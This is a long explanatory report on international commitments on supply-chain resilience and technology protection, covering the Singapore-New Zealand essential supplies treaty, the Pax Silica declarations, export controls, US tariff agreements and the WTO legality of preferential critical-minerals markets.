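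## Writing commitments on supply-chain resilience and technology protection

A jointly financed refinery takes years to produce metal, but a shortage can begin within a month. Governments therefore also promise to warn each other of shortages, keep exports flowing in a crisis and keep sensitive technology away from rivals. These promises are easy to make, but their value depends on what each government can do at home. A government cannot warn a partner of a shortage it has not noticed, or stop an export that its own law allows.

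### Warning a partner of a shortage

A government has to know who supplies its companies before it can give useful warning. Customs records show how much gallium a country imports, but not the gallium inside an imported laser. Manufacturers usually know their direct suppliers but often have only a rough idea of who supplies those companies. The European Union tried to fill this gap with its Critical Raw Materials Act of 2024, which required large makers of advanced chips, batteries and some other products to trace where their strategic raw materials came from. A government without such a law has to ask companies for this information, and they may prefer not to reveal a weakness.

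Officials also need permission to pass on what they learn. Stock levels and supply contracts are commercial secrets, and sharing them with a foreign government may break confidentiality rules at home. Two governments can avoid some of these problems by exchanging totals, such as the weeks of supply left across an industry. Even then, a warning can make a shortage worse if the partner rushes to buy, so the agreement should also cover what each side does after receiving one.

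### The Singapore-New Zealand agreement on essential supplies

In April 2020, Singapore and New Zealand issued a non-binding declaration that they would not restrict exports of goods needed to fight COVID-19 and would remove customs duties on listed products (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Declaration on Trade in Essential Goods*). They later developed this into a treaty, the Agreement on Trade in Essential Supplies (AOTES). Ministers signed it on 4 May 2026, and it entered into force on 17 July (New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, *Agreement on Trade in Essential Supplies with Singapore*).

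The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main WTO treaty on goods, generally forbids governments to ban or limit exports, but Article XI:2(a) allows temporary restrictions that prevent or relieve a critical shortage of food or other essential products. Under the agreement, Singapore and New Zealand have given up that exception in their trade with each other for an agreed list of goods. MFAT's *AOTES National Interest Analysis*, which officials prepared before the signing, describes this as new at treaty level.

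The agreement applies only when a supply chain disruption has happened or is imminent and the goods are on the list. New Zealand asked to include goods that it buys from Singapore, could not easily make itself in a crisis, and would struggle to replace or find elsewhere. Its list is mostly fuels, health products and construction inputs, while Singapore's is mostly food and other primary products. Either government can call an urgent meeting to add or remove a product, an approach officials chose over trying to predict the next crisis. The other government must reply within five days and meet within ten.

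During a disruption, the two governments must also speed listed goods through customs, help keep transport services open and share information through national contact points. A government that plans a measure likely to harm trade in these goods must consult the other, and must withdraw the measure as soon as practicable once the reason for it ends. Both must avoid unnecessary actions that would worsen the disruption, and this duty could be read to cover panic buying.

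Wide exceptions still let each government restrict exports for national security, to protect human, animal or plant life, or to conserve natural resources that could run out. Singapore has an extra exception, because an older clause in the two countries' trade agreement lets it act against critical shortages of essential imports. To use it, Singapore would need to have listed the goods as essential in its own law and to face major difficulties. It could not discriminate arbitrarily against New Zealand or use the clause as a disguised trade barrier. MFAT considers these conditions a high threshold but lists the clause as the agreement's main disadvantage.

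The agreement does not guarantee supply. Companies decide whom to sell to, so if a refinery in Singapore gets a better offer from another country, New Zealand has no claim on the fuel. The governments promised only that their own laws would not block trade, which is why New Zealand needed no new legislation. As far as its officials know, New Zealand has never used the shortage exception.

Dexter, a New Zealand political reporter, points out that Singapore was very unlikely to cut off the fuel anyway. New Zealand's farmers need diesel to grow the food that Singapore imports. The two governments therefore gave up little by making a promise they already wanted to keep. A future government facing empty shelves might feel differently, but it would find the promise hard to escape. The treaty is part of the wider trade agreement, whose dispute procedure covers it. A government can withdraw only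 from that whole agreement, on 180 days' notice, so it could not drop the export promise without the other's consent unless it gave up its other trade benefits too. A dispute panel's ruling could still easily come after the shortage had ended.

NZIBF, a New Zealand business group, supports the Singapore-New Zealand treaty as evidence that small countries can influence events by cooperating. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, hopes other countries will adopt the same standard, according to Mothership (2026), a Singaporean news site. A similar agreement would do less to protect supplies of the metals used in AI hardware. China cites national security for the export controls it has imposed since 2023, and the Singapore-New Zealand treaty still allows either side to restrict exports for that reason.

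### Binding promises to try

Singapore supplies 55% of Australia's petrol, 15% of its diesel and 23% of its aviation fuel, according to the Australian Foreign Minister's *Australia and Singapore sign landmark Protocol on Economic Resilience and Essential Supplies* (2026). The two governments signed the protocol on 27 July 2026. They chose softer wording than that of the New Zealand agreement, which had taken effect ten days earlier. Under the annex, published by Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade (DFAT) as *Economic Resilience and Essential Supplies*, each government "shall endeavour" not to use the shortage exception. A government that uses it anyway must seek to limit the restriction to what is necessary, consider the harm to its partner and give notice first.

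| Text | Binding? | Goods | Promise on exports during a shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore-New Zealand declaration, 2020 | No | Goods for fighting COVID-19 | "will not" restrict |
| Singapore-New Zealand agreement, 2026 | Yes | Agreed list, mainly fuels, health products, building inputs and food | Cannot use the GATT shortage exception |
| Singapore-Australia annex, 2026 | Yes | Petroleum oils, liquefied natural gas and goods named in a memorandum | "shall endeavour" not to restrict |
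| US-Australia minerals framework, 2025 | No | Critical minerals | None |

The non-binding declaration of 2020 therefore contained a firmer promise about exports than the binding Australian annex. A government that restricts fuel exports after trying to avoid it has probably complied with the annex, as long as it gave notice and limited the damage. The annex's compulsory requirements are procedural. A government that receives a written request for emergency consultations must reply and begin talks within 30 days. That is a long time in a petrol emergency, and longer than the ten days for a meeting under the American minerals frameworks.

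An advantage of the Australian approach is that officials could add goods such as minerals or chips without amending the treaty. The treaty names only petroleum oils and natural gas. A separate memorandum lists the other goods critical to either economy, and officials can change that list under the memorandum's own terms.

### Aligning export controls

A government that promises to keep supplying goods to a partner often also promises to stop those goods from reaching someone else. To keep the second promise, it needs a list of controlled goods, a law that lets it refuse a licence, officials who can tell whether a buyer is what it claims to be, and customs officers who can identify which containers to inspect.

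Export laws are hard to apply to remote computing, because a company that rents advanced chips in a foreign data centre never receives any goods. The US Commerce Department moved to restrict this kind of access in November 2026, according to *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* (2026), an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. A partner that wanted to match the American rule would need the power to make data-centre operators identify their customers, which an ordinary export law may not provide.

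When partners align their export controls, the burden falls on whichever one makes the restricted product. On 23 June 2026 the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed his country up to Pax Silica, a US-led group that cooperates on the supply chains behind AI. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that in the same week the Dutch government was lobbying Congress against a bill that would let Washington block ASML from selling some of its machines to China. The two governments already agreed on restricting the machines that make advanced AI chips but, according to Phoenix Television, a Hong Kong broadcaster, still disagreed about selling and servicing machines for older kinds of chip. Sjoerdsma argued that cooperation had to be voluntary and equal, and objected that parts of the bill would let Washington interfere in Dutch national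 security and business decisions.

Sjoerdsma could sign on to Pax Silica and object to the bill in the same week because Pax Silica's texts require less than the bill does. Its members promise to cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies" on sensitive technology. They have no common list of such technology, and no member has to refuse a sale because another member would. This makes the group easy to join but leaves the hardest question about ASML to be settled by pressure between two governments.

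### Screening investment and protecting research

Investment screening stops a rival from buying a technology it cannot import. A government needs a law that lets it review a purchase before completion. It also needs to find out who ultimately owns the buyer, which can be difficult when the money passes through several funds. Britain, for instance, requires buyers to notify the government before they complete many acquisitions in AI and other sensitive sectors.

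Partner governments gain most from screening foreign investments when they compare cases. An investor blocked from buying a chip designer in one country may try a similar company in another, and the second government will decide better if it knows why the first refused. Companies' filings are confidential, so a promise to share them needs a legal basis. Congress provided one in 2018, when it amended the American screening law to let officials share such information with allied governments for national security purposes. If a partner country has no equivalent rule, information under a memorandum may flow in only one direction.

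Governments find research security harder to promise because they do not run most universities. They can attach conditions to grants, refuse visas or apply export law to knowledge as well as goods. In American law, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, so two partners that want joint laboratories need to check that their researchers may legally share what they know. The American technology deal with Sweden does not authorise any transfer of controlled information and leaves this to other arrangements. A strict research-security clause can also work against the rest of an agreement if it discourages the staff exchanges the governments have promised.

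### Protecting ports, cables, energy and data centres

Private companies, some of them foreign, own much of the infrastructure behind AI. A government needs powers to set security standards, demand reports of break-ins and exclude risky suppliers before it promises a partner that it will protect a port or data centre. It also needs to know which sites depend on each other, because a well-secured data centre is of little use if its only substation fails.

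Undersea cables are the most difficult case because no government controls the whole route. Long stretches lie outside any country's territorial waters. If a crew damages a cable there, usually only the ship's flag state or the crew members' own countries can prosecute them. Joint patrols and repair ships help more than a declaration. Two governments could also agree in advance to speed up permits for each other's repair ships, which would require no new military capacity.

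### How pairs of governments joined Pax Silica

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, launched Pax Silica on 12 December 2025. According to the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026), he signed the founding declaration with representatives of Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Australia and Britain. The declaration is non-binding. Its aims include reducing coercive dependencies, addressing weak points in AI supply chains and protecting sensitive technologies, and it calls for coordinated investment (Evertiq, 2026).

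The declaration also offers trusted partners access to the full range of technology behind AI. Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls this a reversal of the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan to ration advanced chips by country that the US government rescinded in May 2025. As of March 2026, the offer had no licensing requirements.

Ten more partners signed around the group's second summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24, according to Britain News (2026). They were Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Panama and the European Union. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) confirms the EU's signature. The Standard counted 26 by late November. Canada took part in the launch summit, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, but was not among the 24.

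ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* describes a hub-and-spoke structure in which everyone signs one declaration and the United States makes separate agreements with individual partners. Britain, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Finland have signed both the declaration and a separate agreement called a Technology Prosperity Deal. The separate agreements let Washington ask each partner for what it does best. But the structure does little to help the partners cooperate with each other. South Korea and the Netherlands, for example, would still have to agree on how to warn each other of shortages.

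Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips, has not signed the declaration, but it endorsed the principles in a joint statement with the United States on economic security cooperation. It probably did not sign because the signatory governments do not recognise it as a state. The bilateral statement let the United States include a supplier the group could hardly do without, without the other members having to sign a document alongside Taiwan.

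### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten of the members signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The full text, in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), refers to AI as "super intelligence" and includes a footnote for participants who prefer the term "AI".

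Most of the declaration defines what the signatories want to protect. Sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains, if a hostile actor could use them to gain a military or intelligence advantage or "undue economic leverage". Export controls have traditionally concentrated on military use, but the inclusion of economic leverage means that a process for making magnets could qualify even if it had no special value to an army. Critical infrastructure includes ports, transport, communications and energy, along with the digital platforms that manage them. Each government still decides which companies and sites the definitions cover.

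The signatories also resolved to set up working groups. The State Department proposed five, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply-chain cooperation, secure industrial hubs, and AI security and resilience. The declaration does not give the groups a budget, a chair or a deadline. *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), a report by the Emirati state news agency WAM, says participants discussed what the groups could deliver within six months. May 2027 is therefore a fair time to check what they have done. A list of contact points and a common form for reporting shortages would be a sensible first product, since neither needs a new law.

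Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign in the following week, according to a Financial Times report cited by Anews, a Turkish outlet. The Standard still reported ten signatories in late November, and it is unconfirmed whether any of the four has signed since. All four had signed the first declaration, so they belong to Pax Silica either way.

The funding is also uncertain. In March 2026 the State Department announced plans to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor supply chains. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), from the small American outlet Bureaucracy Times, could not establish how much of this money Congress had approved or the department had spent. ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* had already questioned whether the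 initiative would be enough by itself.

### Tracking shipments through Panama

The most concrete Pax Silica project is a pilot in Panama. The State Department wants a platform that gives vetted shipments of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals a digital credential recording their origin. Customs officers could then clear those shipments faster and spend their time on riskier ones. The platform would combine cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, and use AI to assess risk. If it worked in Panama, the department would extend it to other Pax Silica members.

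On 12 August 2026 the department invited bids for the project, which it calls the Silicon Highway, for an award of up to $50 million. Applications closed eight days later, which left little time to design a system that had to work with the existing software of ports, shippers and a foreign customs service. The public listing showed total funding of $0, although the department had described a commitment of up to $50 million for the pilot and any expansion. Bureaucracy Times had not been able to verify an award by 17 November, but notes that this does not prove there was none.

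Panama's task is harder than buying software, because its customs service needs legal authority to prioritize some cargo and companies that fail the vetting need a way to correct mistakes. The platform would also hold a detailed record of who is shipping AI chips to whom, which would make it valuable to a thief, and it fits the San Francisco Declaration's definition of critical infrastructure.

### Coercive dependencies, old and new

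The State Department says Pax Silica is meant to reduce "coercive dependencies", which VOA (2026) explains as reliance on suppliers that could use their position to pressure other countries. VOA also reports that the department denied wanting to isolate anyone. Readers can see the connection to China without either declaration needing to name it. Jiji Press's *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026) describes the second declaration as written with China in mind, at a time when Washington was complaining that Beijing had not eased its rare earth restrictions enough.

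Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, responded that AI should benefit everyone, according to VOA. Mao objected to sorting countries by ideology and to exclusive AI clubs. The charge of exclusivity has some force, since the group offers technology to partners that Washington trusts, and China is plainly not one of them. The charge about ideology is weaker because members include Gulf monarchies and Kazakhstan, which also belongs to the World AI Cooperation Organization that China launched in July 2026. Members also do not have to cut ties with Beijing. Days after signing in San Francisco, Australia agreed to hold talks with China on AI safety and governance, and Singapore's prime minister discussed practical cooperation in healthcare and manufacturing.

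Some European critics worry instead that members are replacing dependence on China with dependence on the United States. infoLibre's *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica* (2026), an article from the French outlet Mediapart, describes the EU's accession as a form of vassalage. It quotes the political scientist Benjamin Bürbaumer, who sees an American attempt to secure the whole AI value chain, from raw materials to customers. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* adds that Europe's lack of a coherent industrial policy for semiconductors weakens its bargaining position.

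Helberg told the Financial Times that "digital sovereignty" can push countries to invest in duplicate, inefficient systems, according to XYZ's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*. Erez Askal, who heads Israel's national AI directorate, argues in Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* that countries achieve real sovereignty through deep alliances, which he calls "Collaborative Sovereignty".

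Both replies are reasonable about cost, because few countries could afford their own chip factories and leading AI models. But neither addresses leverage, since a cheap and friendly supplier can still cut off its customers. Britain and Australia were founding members, yet the US government asked companies to withhold new models from British testers in September 2026 and restricted the most advanced models to American nationals. The risk is smaller for members that the United States needs in return. Dutch chipmaking machines, Japanese materials and South Korean memory chips give their governments bargaining power, while a country that mainly buys finished technology has much less.

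Buyers would have more protection if members promised not to cut each other off from listed chips and models during a shortage. Singapore and New Zealand have made a similar promise to each other, but the San Francisco Declaration contains none. Washington would probably insist on a national security exception, which would have covered both the British and Australian restrictions.

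## Connecting cooperation to trade agreements and tariffs

Singapore and New Zealand made their promise on essential supplies hard to back out of by attaching it to an existing trade agreement. Most of the American texts on minerals and technology are not attached to a treaty like that, though many came out of tariff negotiations.

### What a trade agreement adds to a memorandum

Governments need a trade agreement, rather than a memorandum, to set binding limits on tariffs. In the agreement, each government commits to maximum rates on thousands of products, so exporters can plan around them. A legislature usually has to approve the agreement, so a new minister cannot drop the terms alone. If one government breaks the terms, the other can take the dispute to a panel. If it wins and the violation continues, it can raise its own tariffs in return.

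A trade agreement also lets two governments favour each other. Under the WTO's most-favoured-nation rule, a member normally has to offer every other member the lowest tariff it offers anyone. Article XXIV of the GATT exempts free trade areas, but only if their members remove barriers on "substantially all the trade" between them, so two governments cannot use it to cut tariffs on gallium and rare earths alone.

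These protections have been weaker in practice since 2025. South Korea has had a free trade agreement with the United States since 2012 but still faced a 25% tariff. Canada has one too, but Price (2026), in *A Whirlwind Year For Trade Sets Up A Consequential Steel Summit*, reports that the United States used Section 338 of a 1930 tariff law for the first time in more than 70 years to charge a 50% tariff on certain Canadian products. The duties now cover $20 billion of goods.

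### Building on a treaty: the European Union and Britain

The safest way to connect cooperation to trade law is to negotiate the trade agreement first. The EU and Britain have traded under their Trade and Cooperation Agreement since 2021. It removes tariffs on goods that meet its rules of origin, and either side can leave on twelve months' notice. The EU used its dispute procedure to challenge a British ban on sandeel fishing and won part of the case in 2025.

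When EU and UK leaders met in Brussels on 20 November 2026, they had just finished the joint review that Article 776 of the agreement requires. The Council of the EU's *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2026) records their finding that the agreement "functions effectively", although some barriers need more work. The leaders presented their newer projects, including a security and defence partnership, as building on the agreement.

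Any digital partnership between the EU and Britain can also rely on the treaty's digital trade chapter, which stops either side from requiring companies to keep data on its own territory. If a new project fails, the tariff terms stay the same. However, the arrangement doesn't give either side much leverage to make the other keep its promises. For example, the EU cannot raise a tariff to penalize Britain for being slow to carry out a promise in a summit statement.

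### Putting minerals inside a tariff deal: South Korea

In the US-South Korea deal of 29 October 2025, the United States cut its tariff on South Korean cars from 25% to 15%, and South Korea promised $350 billion of investment, including $150 billion in shipbuilding. As part of the same package, according to Gray, the South Korean company POSCO International is to develop rare earth refining and magnet manufacturing in the United States. The minerals work is a small part of the deal.

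Investment has been slow to start. South Korea confirmed its first project, a gas-fired power plant in Texas, only in September 2026, after President Trump complained about the pace. Trump has also said that South Korea will back a natural gas pipeline, but Seoul is still considering whether the pipeline would be profitable. According to *Status of Asian nations' trade talks with Trump* (2026), the United States kept South Korea's tariff rate at 15% in November but said it could rise, depending on further talks and progress with existing deals. Japan, whose rate is also capped at 15%, could face 20% if Washington decides it has fallen short on its promises, including those on investment.

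This kind of tariff threat probably gets a partner's attention faster than a review meeting would. But it covers the whole package, so a country that had kept all its promises on magnets could still face higher tariffs on its exports because of a dispute over a pipeline. The United States similarly suspended its technology deal with Britain over trade.

### Economic security clauses in the Agreements on Reciprocal Trade

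An Agreement on Reciprocal Trade pairs tariff terms with economic security obligations. Public Citizen's *The Trump Administration’s Many Tools for Seizing Critical Minerals Abroad* describes these agreements as binding and enforceable, and says partners negotiated them to reduce the "reciprocal" tariffs Trump had announced in 2025. They are much firmer than the minerals memorandums, at least in what they require of the partner.

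The trade agreements that Malaysia and Cambodia signed with the United States in October 2025 require both countries to ban imports of "goods mined, produced, or manufactured wholly or in part by forced or compulsory labor". This labour rule also affects supply chains. JD Supra's *Trump Administration strikes trade agreements with four Southeast Asian countries* points out that each country "may" recognise American findings about particular companies, which could extend the ban to businesses on the US list concerning forced labour of Uyghurs in China. The word "may" leaves that decision to Malaysia and Cambodia, so the clause does not automatically apply the US list.

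Malaysia also agreed to match certain import restrictions that the United States places on third countries for security reasons, or to agree on a timetable for doing so. Another clause lets the United States end the agreement if Malaysia enters an economic arrangement, for example with China, that undermines American interests. RANE's *Kuala Lumpur Declares Trade Deal Null and Void* (2026) reports that Malaysian critics called this clause a "poison pill" and attacked the whole agreement as rushed, lopsided and a possible threat to sovereignty.

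The American argument for such clauses is that Chinese goods could otherwise enter the United States through a partner with a low tariff. That is a real problem, but rules on where a product was made can deal with much of it. The termination clause goes further by making Malaysia's tariff depend on which other countries it signs agreements with, and China is Malaysia's largest trading partner.

Argentina's agreement, signed in February 2026, words the two sides' duties differently. SAFE lists terms on mineral pricing and scrutiny of asset sales, while two American public lenders "shall consider supporting investments in Argentina", a duty a lender can meet by reading an application and rejecting it. Cambodia's agreement also covers asset sales but not mineral prices.

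### What the Supreme Court ruling did to the deals

On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not let a president impose tariffs. CFR's *Tracking Trump's Trade Deals* summarises the Court's reasoning as being that the power to tax belongs to Congress. Congress has delegated some of that power in other laws, which the ruling did not affect. The ruling ended the reciprocal tariffs, and the government has since refunded most of the money it had collected from them. Trading partners had already made lasting concessions to get those tariffs reduced.

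| Date (2026) | What the United States charged | Advantage of having a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Until 20 February | Emergency tariffs at rates that varied by country, such as 19% for Malaysia | A lower rate and some exempt products |
| From 24 February | A temporary 10% on all partners under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, for 150 days | None in the general rate |
| From 24 July | 10% or 12.5% on most goods from most of 60 economies under Section 301 of the same act, over forced labour | Up to 2.5 percentage points, or a capped total rate for five partners |
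| 25 November | New tariffs announced on 14 partners | Japan and South Korea stay at 15% for now |

*Malaysia is the first country to cancel the US tariff agreement*, from Vietnam's WTO Center, argues that the uniform 10% tariff left Malaysia's agreement with no economic value, since countries without agreements now paid the same rate. This slightly overstates the loss, because the agreement had also exempted 1,711 types of product. However, those products made up only about 12% of Malaysia's exports to the United States in 2024, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *Malaysia says US trade pact no longer applies after tariff ruling*.

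Bloomberg's *EU Halts US Trade Deal as Tariff Turmoil Creates Uncertainty* (2026) reported that EU lawmakers suspended work on approving their trade deal with the United States three days after the ruling because they wanted clarity on tariffs first. In March, Malaysia's trade minister said that his country's agreement with the United States was "no longer applicable", but neither government had given formal written notice to end it, so its legal status was unclear. This matters for minerals because the agreement contains Malaysia's promise not to ban or limit exports to the United States, while the separate minerals memorandum contains only weaker promises.

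Argentina tried to save its trade deal with the United States, which President Javier Milei's government did not have the votes to ratify. In October 2026 the two countries signed a protocol that removed the references to the reciprocal tariffs. UA.News' *Argentina and US amend trade deal for ratification* reports that the change was meant to let Milei send the agreement to Congress. By then Argentina had wider duty-free access to protect. Under the July tariffs, the number of its product categories that enter the United States without duty rose from 1,675 to 2,212, according to MercoPress' *New US tariff scheme expands Argentine zero-duty lines to 2,212* (2026).

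With the July duties, the forced-labour clauses began to affect tariff rates. USTR, the office of the US trade representative, counted ten partners that had promised a ban in their agreements, which qualified them for the 10% rate. Malaysia was on the 10% list despite its minister's declaration. But a country could also get that rate without an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade if it had a ban or had started to introduce one. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) lists Canada and Britain among the 17 partners at 10%.

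Australia was not among the 17. AP's *US tariff hikes linked to claims of foreign forced labor* (2026) reported that Australia's trade minister called the new duties "completely unjustified". The duties exempt some raw materials, which may have spared part of Australia's mineral exports, but the country's minerals framework did not get it a lower rate.

Fulcrum's *Malaysia-US Agreement on Reciprocal Tariffs* casts doubt on whether a new agreement would end Malaysia's uncertainty while Washington keeps opening investigations that can lead to new tariffs. That doubt seems justified, because the United States changed the legal basis of its tariffs twice in five months, while a partner that changes its labour law or export rules will find those changes hard to reverse.

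### Standing in for a trade agreement: Japan in 2023

The United States and Japan once used a minerals agreement in place of a free trade agreement for one purpose, a U.S. tax credit for electric cars. Under the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, an American buyer could claim up to $7,500. For half of the credit, a rising share of the value of the battery's minerals had to come from extraction or processing in the United States or a country with which it had a free trade agreement, or from recycling in North America. Japan makes many battery materials but had no comprehensive free trade agreement with the United States.

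Congress had not defined "free trade agreement" in the act. In March 2023 the Biden administration signed a short agreement with Japan on cobalt, graphite, lithium, manganese and nickel, in which the two governments promised not to charge duties on exports of these minerals to each other. The US Treasury then treated it as a free trade agreement for purposes of the credit. It would not have met the WTO's definition, which requires an agreement to cover substantially all the trade between its members, because five minerals are only a small part of the trade between two large economies.

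Members of Congress from both parties objected that the president could not create a free trade agreement without a vote. The administration's method was quick, and the EU and Britain both began talks on similar agreements, but neither concluded one before President Biden left office.

In July 2025 Congress ended the credit for cars acquired after 30 September of that year. This removed the main commercial reason for the agreement less than three years after it was signed, although the promises on export duties did not depend on the credit. A vote in Congress in 2023 would not have ruled out a later repeal, but it might have given the agreement enough supporters to resist one.

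### Leading towards a trade agreement: the European Union in 2026

On 24 April 2026 the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, and Marco Rubio signed a minerals memorandum in Washington. The same day, Šefčovič and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, announced an action plan. According to Quartz, the memorandum covers cooperation from exploration to recycling, including investment, mapping and research, while the action plan covers possible trade measures, including border-adjusted price floors, subsidies and standards-based markets.

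USTR's *Ambassador Jamieson Greer Announces United States-European Union Action Plan* (2026) presents the plan as a step towards "a binding plurilateral agreement", meaning one among several governments rather than all WTO members. Japan and Mexico have action plans with the same aim. White & Case's *Trump administration seeks public input for proposed critical minerals trade agreement* distinguishes the proposed agreement from the State Department's memorandums, which mostly cover cooperation and investment. The trade representative wants an enforceable agreement with a common price mechanism.

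A related plan began at the February 2026 minerals meeting in Washington, which 54 countries and the European Commission attended. According to Gray, the participants asked a new body, the Forum on Resource Geostrategic Engagement (FORGE), to develop a preferential trading area for critical minerals and common ways of supporting prices. Members of the trading area would give each other better terms than they gave outsiders. The Climate Leadership Council's *Mapping U.S. Critical Mineral International Agreements* notes that the US-EU memorandum is meant to complement FORGE. It is still unclear how the trading area would fit with Greer's agreement.

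The harder disagreements are about money and control. Reuters' *Trump's critical minerals pricing plan faces skeptical G7, divided industry* reports that European officials wanted to know who would pay the higher prices, how far down the supply chain the support would reach and who would run the system. Canada and France wanted the G7 to lead. Washington preferred quick bilateral deals that others could join later. It planned to offer binding deals to Japan and the EU by the end of June, perhaps covering five to ten minerals.

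Governments must also agree on how to set a price floor. The Trump administration proposed using an AI program created by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. The program estimates what a metal should cost when labour and processing are included and alleged Chinese manipulation is excluded. European governments did not want a pricing system built by Washington, and Nicola Beer of the European Investment Bank argued for an index of real transactions in Europe. Their objection is a serious one because a small change in the estimated price could move large sums between miners and manufacturers in every member country.

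Tariffs on metal alone would achieve little in some cases. The United States seldom imports lithium carbonate, for instance, but imports many phones that contain lithium. The companies that wrote to Greer broadly agreed that the plan should cover products containing the minerals and concentrate on niche minerals rather than widely traded metals such as copper. They disagreed about whether to set prices. The National Mining Association preferred tax credits and other incentives, even though its members might welcome higher prices.

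### Would a preferential minerals market break WTO rules?

Suppose members of the planned zone set a floor of $500 a kilogram for gallium, and Chinese gallium costs $300. If an importer pays a $200 duty on the Chinese metal but nothing on cheaper metal from a member, the zone discriminates between identical products by origin, which the most-favoured-nation rule forbids. If the members applied the same floor to everyone's gallium, a $200 duty on $300 of metal would still be a 67% tariff, far above the few per cent at which the United States has usually capped its duties on such metals at the WTO. Banning imports priced below $500 would not help either, because in 1978 a trade panel treated a European minimum price for imported tomato concentrate as a forbidden import restriction.

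The free trade exception does not cover a zone for minerals alone, so its members would need another defence, such as environmental protection. Article XX of the GATT allows measures that protect life and health or conserve exhaustible natural resources, as long as governments do not apply them arbitrarily. In the *US–Shrimp* case, WTO judges accepted in principle that the United States could keep out shrimp from fleets that endangered sea turtles, but in 1998 they faulted how it treated different countries. The United States made its rules more flexible and won a second ruling in 2001.

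A "high-standard" minerals market could pass a similar test if a Chinese refinery that met the standard got the same access as an Australian one. It would risk failing if membership depended on alliance. Gray considers the outcome uncertain and expects a challenge. The price floor looks like the weakest part, because a minimum price does not reduce a refinery's pollution, and a government would have to show why an environmental rule needed one.

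Governments could instead cite national security. Article XXI lets a member protect its essential security interests in wartime or another "emergency in international relations", and covers trade in materials for supplying armed forces. The United States has long argued that only the government taking a measure can judge whether its security interests justify it. A WTO panel rejected that position in 2022, when it ruled against US tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States had imposed them under Section 232, a law that lets the president restrict imports found to threaten national security.

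The national security argument is stronger for rare earths than it was for steel, since China has cut off supplies and some rare earths go into weapons. But most go into cars and other civilian goods. China also cites national security for its export controls, and a loose reading of Article XXI would make those controls harder to challenge.

Preferences in government purchasing are easier to defend under trade law. GATT rules on equal treatment largely exempt goods that a government buys for its own purposes, and China has not joined the WTO's separate agreement on procurement. From 1 January 2027, American defence contractors may not supply tungsten mined or processed in China, according to UA.News' *US signs tungsten deals worth up to $2.45 billion*. The GATT exemption does not cover goods bought for commercial resale, so it applies more clearly to a defence stockpile than to Project Vault,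 the American stockpile meant to serve manufacturers.

Subsidies also avoid most of these problems. A government can generally pay its own producers, although other members can object if the payments harm their industries or require the use of domestic goods. For a small market such as gallium, a subsidy and public purchasing could together provide much of the support of a price floor with far less legal risk. Taxpayers would see the cost, which may explain why governments keep returning to border measures such as tariffs.

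This law is hard to enforce at present. The WTO's Appellate Body has not been able to hear cases since 2019, so a government that loses before a panel can leave the dispute unresolved by appealing, as the United States did after the steel case. Gray adds that a complaint is unlikely to target the frameworks themselves because they are not binding. China would have to challenge a particular tariff or subsidy, and it may choose not to. *US critical minerals talks advance with EU, Japan on price floor* reports that Beijing has threatened to retaliate against any bloc aimed at its exports, and an export ban takes effect much sooner than a panel ruling.

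### The tariff threat to allied refineries

The minerals frameworks encourage allies to refine metal, but a Section 232 investigation that the US Commerce Department began in April 2025 could lead to tariffs on that same metal. The investigation covers minerals at every stage from mined ore to finished metal, powder or alloy, as well as products that contain them, including magnets, batteries, microprocessors and electric vehicles.

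On 14 January 2026 Trump accepted the department's finding that these imports threatened national security but imposed no tariffs. His proclamation gave Greer and the commerce secretary 180 days to negotiate agreements with trading partners. They were also to promote price floors, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Negotiations to Adjust Imports* (2026). If the talks failed, it "may be appropriate to impose import restrictions, such as tariffs". The negotiators had to report by 13 July.

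The US Department of Defense is to take a stake in the planned gallium plant at Wagerup. If the United States put a tariff on refined gallium from every country, it would be taxing the output of a plant it partly owned, and American chipmakers would pay more for the metal. A similar tariff on magnets would apply to Japanese magnets, which the US-Japan framework specifically includes.

A tariff could also be designed to help allies. Deaux and Dlouhy, in *Trump holds off new tariffs on critical minerals after security review*, describe a U.S. tariff that would apply only to minerals from countries whose prices were artificially low. Australian gallium would then enter duty-free, while the tariff would raise the price of competing Chinese metal. Whether a tariff helps allies therefore depends on its exemptions, and the frameworks contain no commitment to grant any.

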